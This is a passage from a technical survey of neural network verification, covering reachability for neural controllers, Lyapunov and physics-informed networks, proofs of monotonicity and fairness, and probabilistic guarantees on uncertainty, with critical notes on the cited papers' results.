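Without a Lyapunov function, a verifier can compute which states a controlled system can reach after each step and check that the system avoids unsafe states and arrives at its goal. However, the errors of each step carry over into the next. For example, when a frictionless pendulum makes small swings, its position and velocity can be scaled so that its state moves in a circle. Suppose the verifier starts with a square of possible states and, after each eighth of a turn, encloses the result in an upright square. Each enclosure is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last. After one full swing, the square is 16 times as wide as at the start, although the true set is back where it began.

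A verifier can avoid part of this growth by encoding several steps in one optimisation problem, which keeps the relations between the variables but takes longer to solve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward computation by also working backwards. To prove that a system avoids unsafe states, the method computes a set containing every state from which the system could reach an unsafe one in the last few steps. The forward computation can then stop before those steps, provided that none of its sets contains an unsafe state and its last set does not overlap the backward set. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the method instead needs a set containing only states from which the system is certain to get there.

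Results for their largest controllers were mixed. The last column gives the combined time for the avoidance and goal proofs, since forward analysis covers both in one run.

| System | State variables | Controller | Time covered | Forward only | Forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a motor | 4 | 3 layers of 200 neurons | 2 s | 3.3 s | 25.6 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 1 layer of 1,000 neurons | 10 s | 2,928 s | 793 s |
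| Turning aircraft | 6 | 3 layers of 128 neurons | 1 s | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

The proofs for the car cover only starting states in a very small box, 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in steering angle and speed. They also cover only a limited time, whereas a Lyapunov inequality has no time limit.

### Networks trained on differential equations

A physics-informed network approximates the solution of a differential equation, and its training penalises any failure of its derivatives to satisfy the equation. Li and colleagues use such a penalty to shape their Lyapunov function. It is based on Zubov's theorem, which describes a function $W$ that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, with

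$$\nabla W(x)^\top f(x) = -\Psi(x)\,(1 - W(x))$$

for some function $\Psi$ that is positive away from the target. Their network satisfies this equation only approximately, but that does not invalidate the stability proof, which only needs $W$ to decrease.

A network that stands in for the solution itself needs a stronger guarantee, a limit on its distance from the true solution. Suppose the equation is $\dot{u} = f(u)$ and the network's output is $\hat{u}(t)$. A verifier can try to prove that the residual never exceeds some $r$:

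$$\|\dot{\hat{u}}(t) - f(\hat{u}(t))\| \le r \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, T].$$

Such a proof requires bounds on the network's derivatives as well as its outputs. Li and colleagues designed linear relaxations to compute these bounds for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

The residual alone does not limit the error. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit change in $u$ and the network starts from the correct value, the standard estimate is

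$$\|\hat{u}(t) - u(t)\| \le \frac{r}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

With $r = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the error bound grows from 0.017 at $t = 1$ to 1.47 at $t = 5$. Damping can prevent this growth. For $\dot{u} = -u$, differences between solutions die out, so the same residual keeps the error below 0.01 at all times. An accurate equation solver therefore needs both a small residual and a system that does not amplify errors too much. A verifier that examines only the network can show only that the residual is small.

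### Building the law into the network

The designer of a learned model can also guarantee the law without a verifier, by correcting any prediction that would break it. Suppose a pendulum like Qin and colleagues' is 0.4 m below the pivot and turns at 2 radians per second. Its energy, measured from the pivot, is $-3.424$ joules per kilogram. If the network predicts that the pendulum will be 0.45 m below the pivot and turning at 2.9 radians per second, the energy would rise to $-3.363$. Reducing the predicted speed to about 2.81 brings the energy back to $-3.424$. If the predicted height alone requires more energy than the pendulum has, the correction must lower the height too.

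Ledesma Martin and Pauli describe a method by Kolter and Manek that applies this idea to continuous time with a learned $V$. The network proposes a direction of motion $v$, and the model removes the part that would keep $V$ from falling fast enough:

$$\dot{x} = v - \nabla V(x)\, \frac{\max\!\left(0,\; \nabla V(x)^\top v + \alpha V(x)\right)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}.$$

Multiplying by $\nabla V(x)^\top$ shows that $V$ always falls at a rate of at least $\alpha V$, whatever the network outputs. The guarantee holds for every input, including states far from the training data, and for networks of any size. The corrected model can still be inaccurate, since it can keep the energy from rising and have the wrong amount of friction. The correction also changes the model, so it cannot show whether an existing network obeys the law.

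The same shortcut doesn't work for a controller, because the physical system, not the network, determines the next state. Only the conditions on $V$ itself can be built in. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use several types of network for which $V(0) = 0$ and $V(x) > 0$ hold automatically, so it only remains to verify that $V$ decreases. The best of them also keeps $V$ between two multiples of the squared distance from the origin. On the inverted pendulum, it passed verification after one round of joint training in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average. The types that guarantee only positivity did no better than the ordinary network, needing between 5.3 and 9.4 rounds, and one of them failed in one run out of five.

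## Can a network be proved to be monotonic?

The best Lyapunov networks in the last section satisfy part of their specification by construction, so nobody has to verify that part. Monotonicity is another property that a designer can either build into a network or prove afterwards. A network is monotonic in a set of features if its output never falls when those features rise and all others stay the same:

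$$f(x) \le f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x_i \le x'_i \text{ for the monotonic features and } x_i = x'_i \text{ for the rest.}$$

If the output should fall as a feature rises, reversing the feature's sign gives the same condition.

Wurm (2026) writes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) give the example of university admissions in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, where it seems unfair to prefer one student to another who has a higher test score and is otherwise identical. They add that the constraint can make predictions more accurate if the true relationship is monotonic. Engineers often know such relationships from physics. For example, a higher starting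 level in a tank does not lead to a lower level later if the inflow is the same.

### One fixed reference point

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues wrote monotonicity as a verification problem. They fix a reference input $x^{\text{nom}}$ and require every input above it to score at least as high:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{in}} = \{x : x \ge x^{\text{nom}}\}, \qquad F(x, y) = f(x^{\text{nom}}) - y \le 0.$$

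Because the reference point is fixed, $f(x^{\text{nom}})$ is a constant that can be computed with one run of the network. $F$ is therefore linear in the output, like the robustness specification, so a robustness verifier can handle it. The paper assumes bounded input sets, but its formula omits the upper limit that each feature needs. The paper's experiments cover only image classifiers, the GitHub forecasts and the sum of two digits, not monotonicity.

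Passing this check at one reference point does not make a network monotonic. Take

$$g(x) = \max(0, x) - 1.5\,\max(0, x - 1), \qquad x \in [0, 2].$$

The function $g$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then falls to 0.5 at $x = 2$. It is not monotonic, because $g(1) > g(2)$. With the reference point at 0, every input still passes, because $g$ is never negative. All reference points up to 0.5 pass, and all those between 0.5 and 2 fail.

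Dvijotham and colleagues say that the network is monotonic if the condition holds for every value of $x^{\text{nom}}$, but there are infinitely many values. Checking only a grid of reference points has the same weakness as the pendulum grid in the last section, because the condition can fail between the points. With 28 features and ten values per feature, the grid would also require $10^{28}$ proofs.

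A check at one point is still useful to the person whose data it concerns. Liu and colleagues use a mirrored version, checking whether anyone with lower or equal risk factors could get a higher risk score than that person. They tried it on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the score should rise with four of the 13 features, all of them counts of earlier offences. They trained a small network with a penalty for scores that fall as these counts rise, then plotted one person's score against each count separately. All four curves rose, but the optimiser found an input with a higher score even though none of the four counts was higher. Each curve changes only one count, so the plots don't cover inputs where several counts change at once.

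### Two copies of the network

A verifier can cover all reference points at once by making the reference point a variable too. It runs the network on two inputs, ties the inputs together and solves

$$\text{maximise } f(x) - f(x') \quad \text{subject to } x \le x' \text{ in the monotonic features, } x = x' \text{ in the others.}$$

Monotonicity is a relational specification, which compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs. If the largest possible fall in the score is zero, the network is proved to be monotonic. If it is positive, a lender can compare it with a tolerance.

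Proving monotonicity is, in the worst case, as hard as verifying robustness. Wurm shows this with a network $\hat g(z)$ whose output lies between 0 and 1. The output is 0 everywhere if a given 3-SAT formula has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. The larger network $\max(0, \hat g(z) - t)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, falls as $t$ rises wherever $\hat g(z)$ is positive, so it is monotonic (non-decreasing) in $t$ exactly when the formula has no solution. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved the same hardness for a more general kind of monotonicity rule. The exact problem is harder still for sigmoid networks, and Wurm says this is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or accept incomplete answers.

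The two copies also make relaxations looser. Consider

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 0.5\,\max(0, x - 1), \qquad x \in [-1, 2],$$

which is flat up to 0, rises with slope 1 up to 1 and then rises with slope 0.5. It is monotonic, so the true maximum of $f(x) - f(x')$ is 0. Now relax each copy with triangles. At $x = x' = 0$, the triangles let the first ReLU be $2/3$ in one copy and 0 in the other, and the second ReLU 0 in one copy and $1/3$ in the other. The relaxed difference is

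$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - 0\right) - \left(0 - 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{5}{6},$$

although the two inputs are identical. The proof fails because nothing in the relaxation requires identical inputs to give identical outputs.

Newer verifiers therefore bound the difference between the copies at every neuron. When a ReLU's input rises by $\Delta \ge 0$, its output rises by between 0 and $\Delta$. In the example, this gives $f(x') - f(x) \ge -0.5\,(x' - x)$. The bound is now zero for identical inputs but still negative for all others, so it does not prove monotonicity.

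### The sign of the slope

The third formulation needs only one input. On a box, a network is monotonic in a feature if its slope in that feature is never negative. For a ReLU network, the slope has to be non-negative on each linear piece. In the example,

$$f'(x) = [x > 0] - 0.5\,[x > 1],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Interval bounds over $[-1, 2]$ allow each bracket to be either 0 or 1, so the slope lies in $[-0.5, 1]$, which proves nothing. The value $-0.5$ would require $x > 1$ and $x \le 0$ at the same time. Branch and bound rules this out with one split at $x = 0$.

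| Part of the region | First bracket | Second bracket | Bounds on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1 \le x < 0$ | 0 | 0 | $[0, 0]$ |
| $0 < x \le 2$ | 1 | 0 or 1 | $[0.5, 1]$ |

The slope is never negative in either part, so $f$ is monotonic. The same split works for two copies but creates three cases, since $x$ and $x'$ can both be below 0, both be above 0, or lie on opposite sides of it.

| Formulation | What the verifier varies | Pairs of inputs covered by a proof | Main difficulty |
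|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference point | One input | Only pairs that include the reference point | There are infinitely many reference points |
| Two copies | Both inputs | All pairs in the region | The relaxation can lose the link between the copies |
| Sign of the slope | One input | All pairs in the region, if it is a box | Slopes multiply from layer to layer |

In a deep network, the slope is a product of weight matrices with the derivatives of the activation functions between them. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds this product with linear functions, starting at the last layer and multiplying in one earlier layer at a time. The paper applies these bounds to functions that certify that a controlled system stays in a safe set. A lower bound of zero or more on the relevant slopes would also prove monotonicity, but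 the method is incomplete, so it could fail to prove that some monotonic networks are monotonic.

### A certificate for two-layer blocks

Liu and colleagues check the slope exactly for networks with one hidden layer. If the output is $\sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i^\top x + b_i)$, the slope in feature $\ell$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\, w_{i,\ell}\, z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is not. With $l_i$ and $u_i$ as the limits on the neuron's input, two linear constraints tie $z_i$ to $x$:

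$$w_i^\top x + b_i \le u_i z_i, \qquad w_i^\top x + b_i \ge l_i (1 - z_i).$$

A mixed-integer solver then minimises the slope over all inputs in the box. In the example above, the constraints exclude the impossible combination, because $z_1 = 0$ requires $x \le 0$ and $z_2 = 1$ requires $x \ge 1$. The minimum is 0, so the proof succeeds without a manual split. If a neuron's input is exactly zero, the constraints allow either value of $z_i$, so the check can fail on a monotonic network but never passes a non-monotonic one. The solver can stop as soon as its lower bound on the slope reaches zero. With 100 hidden neurons, verification took less than 4 seconds on a machine with 48 cores.

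This approach does not extend directly to deeper networks, because the slope then contains products of the variables $z_i$ from different layers. Liu and colleagues' direct version needs a new variable for every path through the network. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons has 8,000 paths, and they do not expect solvers to finish within an hour. The two-copy formulation would need only 120 yes-or-no variables for the same network, one per ReLU in each copy, though the solver might still be slow.

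Liu and colleagues instead divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network. But a monotonic network can contain blocks that are not monotonic, since two blocks that each compute $-x$ together compute $x$. They therefore train the network so that every block passes. The training loss penalises negative slopes at 1,024 new random inputs at each step. If the trained network fails the check, they multiply the weight of the penalty by 10 and train again.

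The plain penalty always left the minimum slope slightly below zero, so they added a small constant $b > 0$. The formula they print, $\max(b, -\partial f)^2$, penalises only slopes below $-b$, which loosens the requirement instead of tightening it. This is probably a mistake, and $\max(0, b - \partial f)^2$ would do what they describe.

They compared their networks with two kinds that are monotonic by design. One has only non-negative weights. The other, the deep lattice network, is built from interpolated lookup tables whose entries can only rise in the chosen directions. The results are averages over three training runs.

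| Task | Certified after training | Non-negative weights | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), accuracy | 68.8% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 66.3% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Comments on blog posts, error | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.161 |

The certified networks performed best on every task, and the lattice networks had 1.4 to 3.5 times as many parameters. But the margins are small. On loans, the lead is no larger than the variation between runs, and the 0.9-point lead on COMPAS amounts to about 11 of the 1,235 people in the test set. On the X-rays, Liu and colleagues also trained the large network that processes the images, which the lattice method could not do. When they kept that part fixed, their accuracy was 62.3%, lower than that of every other method in their comparison. They report no results for an unconstrained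 network on these four tasks, so the table does not show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. On MNIST, they did train the same network with and without monotonic constraints to tell two digits apart. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, but the constraints applied to two neurons inside the network, not to input features.

### Building monotonicity in

A network with non-negative weights and rising activation functions is monotonic because sums and compositions of rising functions also rise. This guarantee needs no solver and covers every input, whatever the size of the network. However, if all the activation functions are ReLUs, the slope of such a network can only increase along any rising direction, so it cannot represent the example $f$, whose slope drops from 1 to 0.5. This restriction is the main reason Liu and colleagues give for proving monotonicity after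 training. In one of their certified networks, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic feature to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs alone would not have proved monotonicity.

Other activation functions remove this restriction. The function $\min(z, 1)$ also rises, and it flattens out. With non-negative weights,

$$f(x) = 0.5\,\max(0, x) + 0.5\,\min(\max(0, x),\, 1)$$

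is the example exactly. The poor results for non-negative weights in 2020 therefore say little about newer designs.

Building monotonicity in can also make other proofs cheaper. A monotonic function has its lowest and highest values over a box at two opposite corners, so two runs of the network give its exact range. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this to networks that are not monotonic by subtracting one monotonic network from another. If $f = g - h$ and the box runs from $\underline{x}$ to $\overline{x}$, then

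$$g(\underline{x}) - h(\overline{x}) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; g(\overline{x}) - h(\underline{x}).$$

The choice of $g$ and $h$ affects how tight these bounds are. For $f(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$ on $[0, 2]$, whose true range is $[0, 1]$, one choice gives $[-2, 2]$ and another $[-1, 1]$. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no choice can give an interval shorter than the sum of all the function's rises and falls, which is 2 here. So the bounds are exact only for functions that never change direction. Penalising the interval's length during training brought the length within 0.5% of this minimum. On deep networks, the intervals were 5.1% longer than those of α-CROWN, which optimises linear bounds on the layers, but they took far less time to compute.

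They report no loss of accuracy, which is nearly right. The share of variance that a three-layer network did not explain rose from 0.6% to 1.2% on a pendulum, about as much as results varied between training runs, and from 0.03% to 0.07% on a system of tanks.

For physical systems that are themselves monotonic, the gain can be much larger. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains monotonic networks as barrier certificates, functions that prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It assumes that raising any state variable never lowers a later state, and that an unsafe state stays unsafe if any of its variables increases, as with traffic congestion. The largest states in a region are then the worst case, so the method needs only a finite number of checks on the boundary instead of a search over the whole region. It certified an oscillator network with 13,659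 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, whereas the neural controllers in the last section had at most eight. The method depends on a strong assumption that a pendulum, for example, does not satisfy.

For a new model, it is usually better to build monotonicity in, which Wurm also calls a reasonable response to the difficulty of checking for it. But a bank that must audit a network it already uses needs a proof after training. The block-by-block certificate is of little help in that case, because it can reject a monotonic network that wasn't trained to pass it.

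### Global robustness and fairness

Monotonicity compares pairs of inputs in which one is higher. Other relational specifications compare inputs that are similar. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verify global robustness, which requires that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in a region } \Omega \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

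Norm-bounded robustness fixes one of the two inputs, whereas here both can vary. The condition limits the change in a score rather than a label because a classifier that uses more than one label in a connected region must have a boundary, where inputs can have different labels however close together they are. In a box, the guarantee also extends to inputs more than $\varepsilon$ apart. If $x$ and $x'$ differ by $3\varepsilon$, two intermediate points divide the path into steps of $\varepsilon$, so the scores differ by at most $3\delta$.

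Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes, has the same form. Wurm describes it as a limit on how fast the output can change with the distance between two people, which makes it a case of global robustness. The hard part is choosing the distance, because someone has to decide which differences between applicants should count. Wurm also defines a version of counterfactual fairness, in which changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, must not change the label. Checking this on ReLU networks is as hard as checking monotonicity. But a network that doesn't use the attribute passes automatically, even if it uses other features, such as a postcode, as a proxy for it.

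Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, starts with RaVeN, an existing method that bounds the differences between two copies of the network. If RaVeN finds no proof, SABRE splits the problem into cases according to which copy has the larger input to a given neuron. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours each, and counted a problem as solved if the verifier settled it within the limit.

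| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

Overall, the two methods solved 319 problems, or 39%. The problems for the image networks are only loosely "global", because $\Omega$ is a box of radius 2/256 to 12/256 around a single image. The problems for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu cover its much larger operating ranges.

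Splitting on differences worked better than splitting on single neurons on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, where it solved 23 additional problems and the best method with ordinary splits solved 31. The disadvantage came from the smallest distance, $\varepsilon = 1/256$, where SABRE solved 5 problems and ordinary splitting solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and ordinary splitting solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the weaker overall result on CIFAR-10 to the network having many ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign, so that each split helps only slightly.

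SABRE is incomplete even with unlimited time, because its relaxation never becomes exact. When a ReLU's input is known to be larger in the first copy by $\Delta$, the outputs can still differ by anything from 0 to $\Delta$. This also limits its use for monotonicity, which Fukuda and colleagues did not test. In the example $f$, the inputs of both ReLUs are already known to be at least as large for $x'$ as for $x$, so splitting on their difference adds nothing. The split at $x = 0$ that completes the proof is an ordinary split on a single neuron.

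## Can a network be proved to be uncertain when it should be?

Global robustness limits how much a score can change between similar inputs. A classifier can also go wrong by being too sure of a single answer, and Qin and colleagues describe a specification against this in an appendix. They wanted a digit classifier that always keeps some doubt, measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_j P(j \mid x)\, \ln P(j \mid x).$$

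The entropy $H$ is 0 when one label has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten labels share it equally. The specification requires $H \ge 0.1$ for every image in a small box around a test image. This is a mild requirement, because the network can still give one label about 98.7% of the probability if the rest is spread evenly over the other nine, or about 98% if the rest all goes to one other label.

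### Why the entropy relaxation is loose

Write $S = \sum_k e^{y_k}$, so that $\ln P(j \mid x) = y_j - \ln S$. Multiplying the specification by $S$ gives

$$0.1\,S + \sum_j y_j\, e^{y_j} - S \ln S \;\le\; 0.$$

Qin and colleagues' printed formula is missing the factor $S$ in front of $\ln S$. Without it, a two-label classifier passes when both logits are 0 but fails when both are 1, although it gives each label 50% in both cases. It is unclear whether their code has the same error.

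The term $-S \ln S$ is concave, so a solver can handle it directly. The products $y_j\,e^{y_j}$ are harder to handle, because the error from relaxing the exponential adds to the error from relaxing its product with the logit. For a logit in $[0, 3]$, the relaxed product can reach 38.7 at $y = 1.93$, where the true value is 13.2. This error of 25.5 is four times the largest error from relaxing the exponential alone.

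Qin and colleagues tested the specification on a small digit classifier. The gap between the adversarial and verification bounds was 19.9 percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and close to 44 points at 6/255. For label distances on a much larger network, the gap stayed below 0.9 points.

A limit on the largest probability avoids the products. No label exceeds $p_{\max}$ if, for every label $i$,

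$$(1 - p_{\max})\, e^{y_i} - p_{\max} \sum_{j \ne i} e^{y_j} \;\le\; 0,$$

which takes one linear program per label. With $p_{\max} = 0.979$, a proof would also imply $H \ge 0.1$. Qin and colleagues did not test this form.

Both forms apply the same limit to every image, although the network should be confident about a clearly written digit. Uncertainty is more useful on images unlike anything in the training data.

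### Properties that hold with high probability

Some networks use randomness to estimate uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) switches off randomly chosen neurons each time the network runs. Both methods average the softmax probabilities over many random draws to make a prediction. A property usually can't be proved for the worst possible draw, because a Gaussian weight can take any value, however unlikely.

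Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, replaced the worst draw with a probability. They studied models that compute an output $f(x, z)$ from an input $x$ and random numbers $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Their specification is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(c^\top f(x, z) + d \ge 0\right) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{in}},$$

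so the input is still the worst case, but the random numbers may occasionally cause a violation.

Their method first confines $z$ to a box, which gives limits for every neuron. For any choice of dual variables, the ordinary Lagrangian bound has the form $g + \nu^\top z$, which is linear in $z$. The violation probability is at most the probability that this bound is positive, which is a Gaussian tail, plus the probability that $z$ falls outside the box. For example, suppose $g = -3$, $\nu$ has length 1, and the box lets each of the ten random numbers in $z$ range from $-4$ to $4$. The tail contributes 0.0014 and the box 0.0006, so the violation probability is at most about 0.002. A wider box reduces the probability of falling outside it but loosens the limits on the neurons, so the method uses gradient descent to choose the box and the dual variables together.

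The experiment used a neural process, a model that is given a few points of an unknown function and predicts the rest. It was trained on cumulative distribution functions, which rise from 0 to 1. For target inputs in intervals of width 0.02, the verifier computed an upper and a lower limit on the prediction, each of which holds with at least 99% probability. Both limits rose with the input, as cumulative distribution functions do.

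The abstract also mentions monotonicity and convexity, but the experiment only bounds the output, and a sampled function can decrease while staying between two rising limits. The formulas for these properties also contain errors. The monotonicity condition counts a difference of exactly zero as a violation, so every model fails it when the two inputs are equal. The convexity condition has the wrong sign, so it describes concave functions.

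### From dual variables to penalty functions

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extended this line of work to networks with random weights and to noisy inputs. Their specification limits a quantity that depends on the whole distribution of outputs, usually an average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(y)\right] \le 0 \quad \text{for every input distribution } p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0.$$

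The specification that a network is uncertain about an image sets $c(y)$ to the softmax probability of a label minus a threshold $p_{\max}$. If $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains only distributions that put all their weight on one point of a box, the specification reduces to the usual worst case over that box. A larger $\mathcal{P}_0$ can describe sensor noise whose exact distribution is unknown.

With random weights, even a fixed input gives a distribution at the next layer. Suppose a neuron receives the number 2, multiplies it by a weight of 1, and dropout sets that weight to 0 half of the time. The output is 2 or 0 with equal probability. In general, if layer $k$ turns $x$ into $y$ with probability density $\pi_k(y \mid x)$, the distributions of successive layers satisfy

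$$p_{k+1}(y) = \int \pi_k(y \mid x)\, p_k(x)\, dx.$$

An ordinary dual variable multiplies any mismatch between a neuron's assumed value and the value that the previous layer produces by a fixed coefficient. For distributions, this compares only averages, so it cannot distinguish an output that is 2 or 0 with equal probability from one that is always 1. Berrada and colleagues therefore replace the coefficient with a function $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$ that assigns a number to every possible output, and call the result the functional Lagrangian. The function $y^2$, for example, separates the two cases because its average is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

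For each layer, the verifier adds the following term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_k,\; y \sim \pi_k(x)}\left[\lambda_{k+1}(y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{k+1}}\left[\lambda_{k+1}(y)\right].$$

If $p_{k+1}$ is the distribution that the layer produces, both averages are equal and the term is zero for any penalty function. The verifier then drops the layer equations and chooses each $p_k$ freely. This can only raise the maximum, so the result is a valid upper bound for any choice of penalty functions.

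Dropping the equations also splits the problem into separate pieces. Because an average never exceeds the largest value, each search over distributions at an inner layer becomes a search over single points. If $m_k(x)$ is the average of $\lambda_{k+1}$ over the outputs that layer $k$ produces from the input $x$, the bound is

$$
\max_{x_K}\left[c(x_K) - \lambda_K(x_K)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{x_k}\left[m_k(x_k) - \lambda_k(x_k)\right] + \max_{p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0} \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_0}\, m_0(x_0).
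$$

This bound is exact if $\lambda_K = c$ and $\lambda_k(x)$ is the average final value of $c$ when the network continues from $x$ at layer $k$. Every bracket is then zero, and the last term is the true maximum. Computing these functions is as hard as the original problem, so in practice the verifier uses a simple family of functions and improves its parameters by gradient descent.

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the bound with a random number $X$ that lies in $[0, 1]$ and follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, cut off outside that interval. The aim is to bound the average of $e^{-X}$. Ignoring the distribution gives a bound of 1, reached at $X = 0$. With the penalty function $\lambda(x) = -0.632\,x$, the bound is

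$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1}\left[e^{-x} + 0.632\,x\right] - 0.632 \cdot \mathbb{E}[X] \;=\; 1 - 0.632 \cdot 0.540 \;\approx\; 0.66,$$

and the true average is 0.61. The paper gives 0.37, which is below the true value and so cannot be an upper bound. The error comes from using 1 as the mean of $X$, which is its mean before the cut. The theorem itself is unaffected.

### Which penalty functions can be solved

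With linear penalty functions, the brackets for the inner layers depend only on the average weights and split into one small problem per neuron, which can be solved in closed form. On an ordinary network with fixed weights, this gives the same bound as the 2018 dual method. With quadratic penalty functions, the brackets also depend on variances and correlations. Their subproblems need a semidefinite relaxation, and the resulting bound on an ordinary ReLU network equals that of an earlier semidefinite verifier.

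The final bracket contains the softmax. For a linear $\lambda_K$, Berrada and colleagues maximize the bracket exactly by trying every combination in which each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten labels give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which a cluster of processors can check in milliseconds, but 100 labels would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$. A quick gradient search is enough while the penalty functions are still being optimized, but the final bound needs the exact maximum, because an underestimate would make the proof invalid.

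The method also assumes that every layer's output is bounded. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so Berrada and colleagues cut them off at three standard deviations, and their proofs apply to this truncated network. One of their Bayesian networks is listed as having 2,000 parameters. With that many weights, fewer than 1% of draws from the original distribution would have every weight within the limits. The proofs also apply to the exact average over all draws, whereas a system in use averages a finite sample.

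### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main experiment tested whether a classifier's uncertainty can be used to detect images from outside its training data. Networks trained on handwritten digits had to detect letters, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images from CIFAR-100. The detector flags an image as coming from outside the training data if the network's highest average class probability is below a threshold, and an attacker alters the outside images to raise that probability.

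The usual score for a detector that uses confidence to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC replaces each unfamiliar image's confidence with its proven upper limit. The baseline is bound propagation alone, which allows the random weights to take their worst values.

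| Network | Random part | Radius | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 2 layers of 128 | all weights | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| | | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| | | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| LeNet (convolutional, digits) | one dropout layer | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| | | 0.03 | 0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
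| | | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | one dropout layer | 0.001 | 0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| VGG-32 (CIFAR-10) | one dropout layer | 0.001 | 0% | 25.8% | 64.7% |
| VGG-64 (CIFAR-10) | one dropout layer | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The improvement over the baseline is large, but most of the guarantees are weak in absolute terms. A detector that ignores the image and guesses has an AUC of 50%, which no attack can lower. Only the Bayesian network at radii of 0.01 and 0.03 is guaranteed a higher AUC. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 networks is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The attack on the Bayesian network was also weak, since the network's AUC under attack rises with the radius, although a larger radius gives the attacker more options.

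The networks are smaller than the paper's results table indicates. The table lists 11.8 million neurons for VGG-64, but the layer sizes in the appendix add up to about 92,000, exactly 128 times fewer. The verifier ran on one or two processor cores. For VGG-64, the median time per image was 372 seconds for bound propagation and another 49 seconds for the functional Lagrangian. Tighter starting bounds did not always help. On the Bayesian network at a radius of 0.01, switching to simple interval bounds cut the total time from 79 to 14 seconds and raised the guaranteed AUC slightly, to 67.5%.

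### Bayesian classifiers and noisy inputs

Berrada and colleagues also proved robustness for Bayesian digit classifiers from earlier work by Wicker and colleagues. The specification requires the true label to have the highest average probability throughout the box. With one hidden layer of 512 neurons and a radius of 0.025, the functional Lagrangian raised the proved share of 500 test images from the baseline's 60.2% to 74.6%, while attacks failed on 82.8%. With two hidden layers, 1,024 neurons in total and a radius of only 0.001, it raised the proved share from 39.4% to 42.4%, while attacks failed on 74.8%. On a graphics processor, the baseline took about 17 seconds per image and the functional Lagrangian took nearly nine minutes more.

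In the last experiment, the weights were fixed and the input was noisy. Each pixel of a foreign image received independent noise between $-0.04$ and $0.04$, with an unknown distribution that had to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\omega}\right] \le e^{\sigma^2 t^2/2} \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with } \sigma = 0.1.$$

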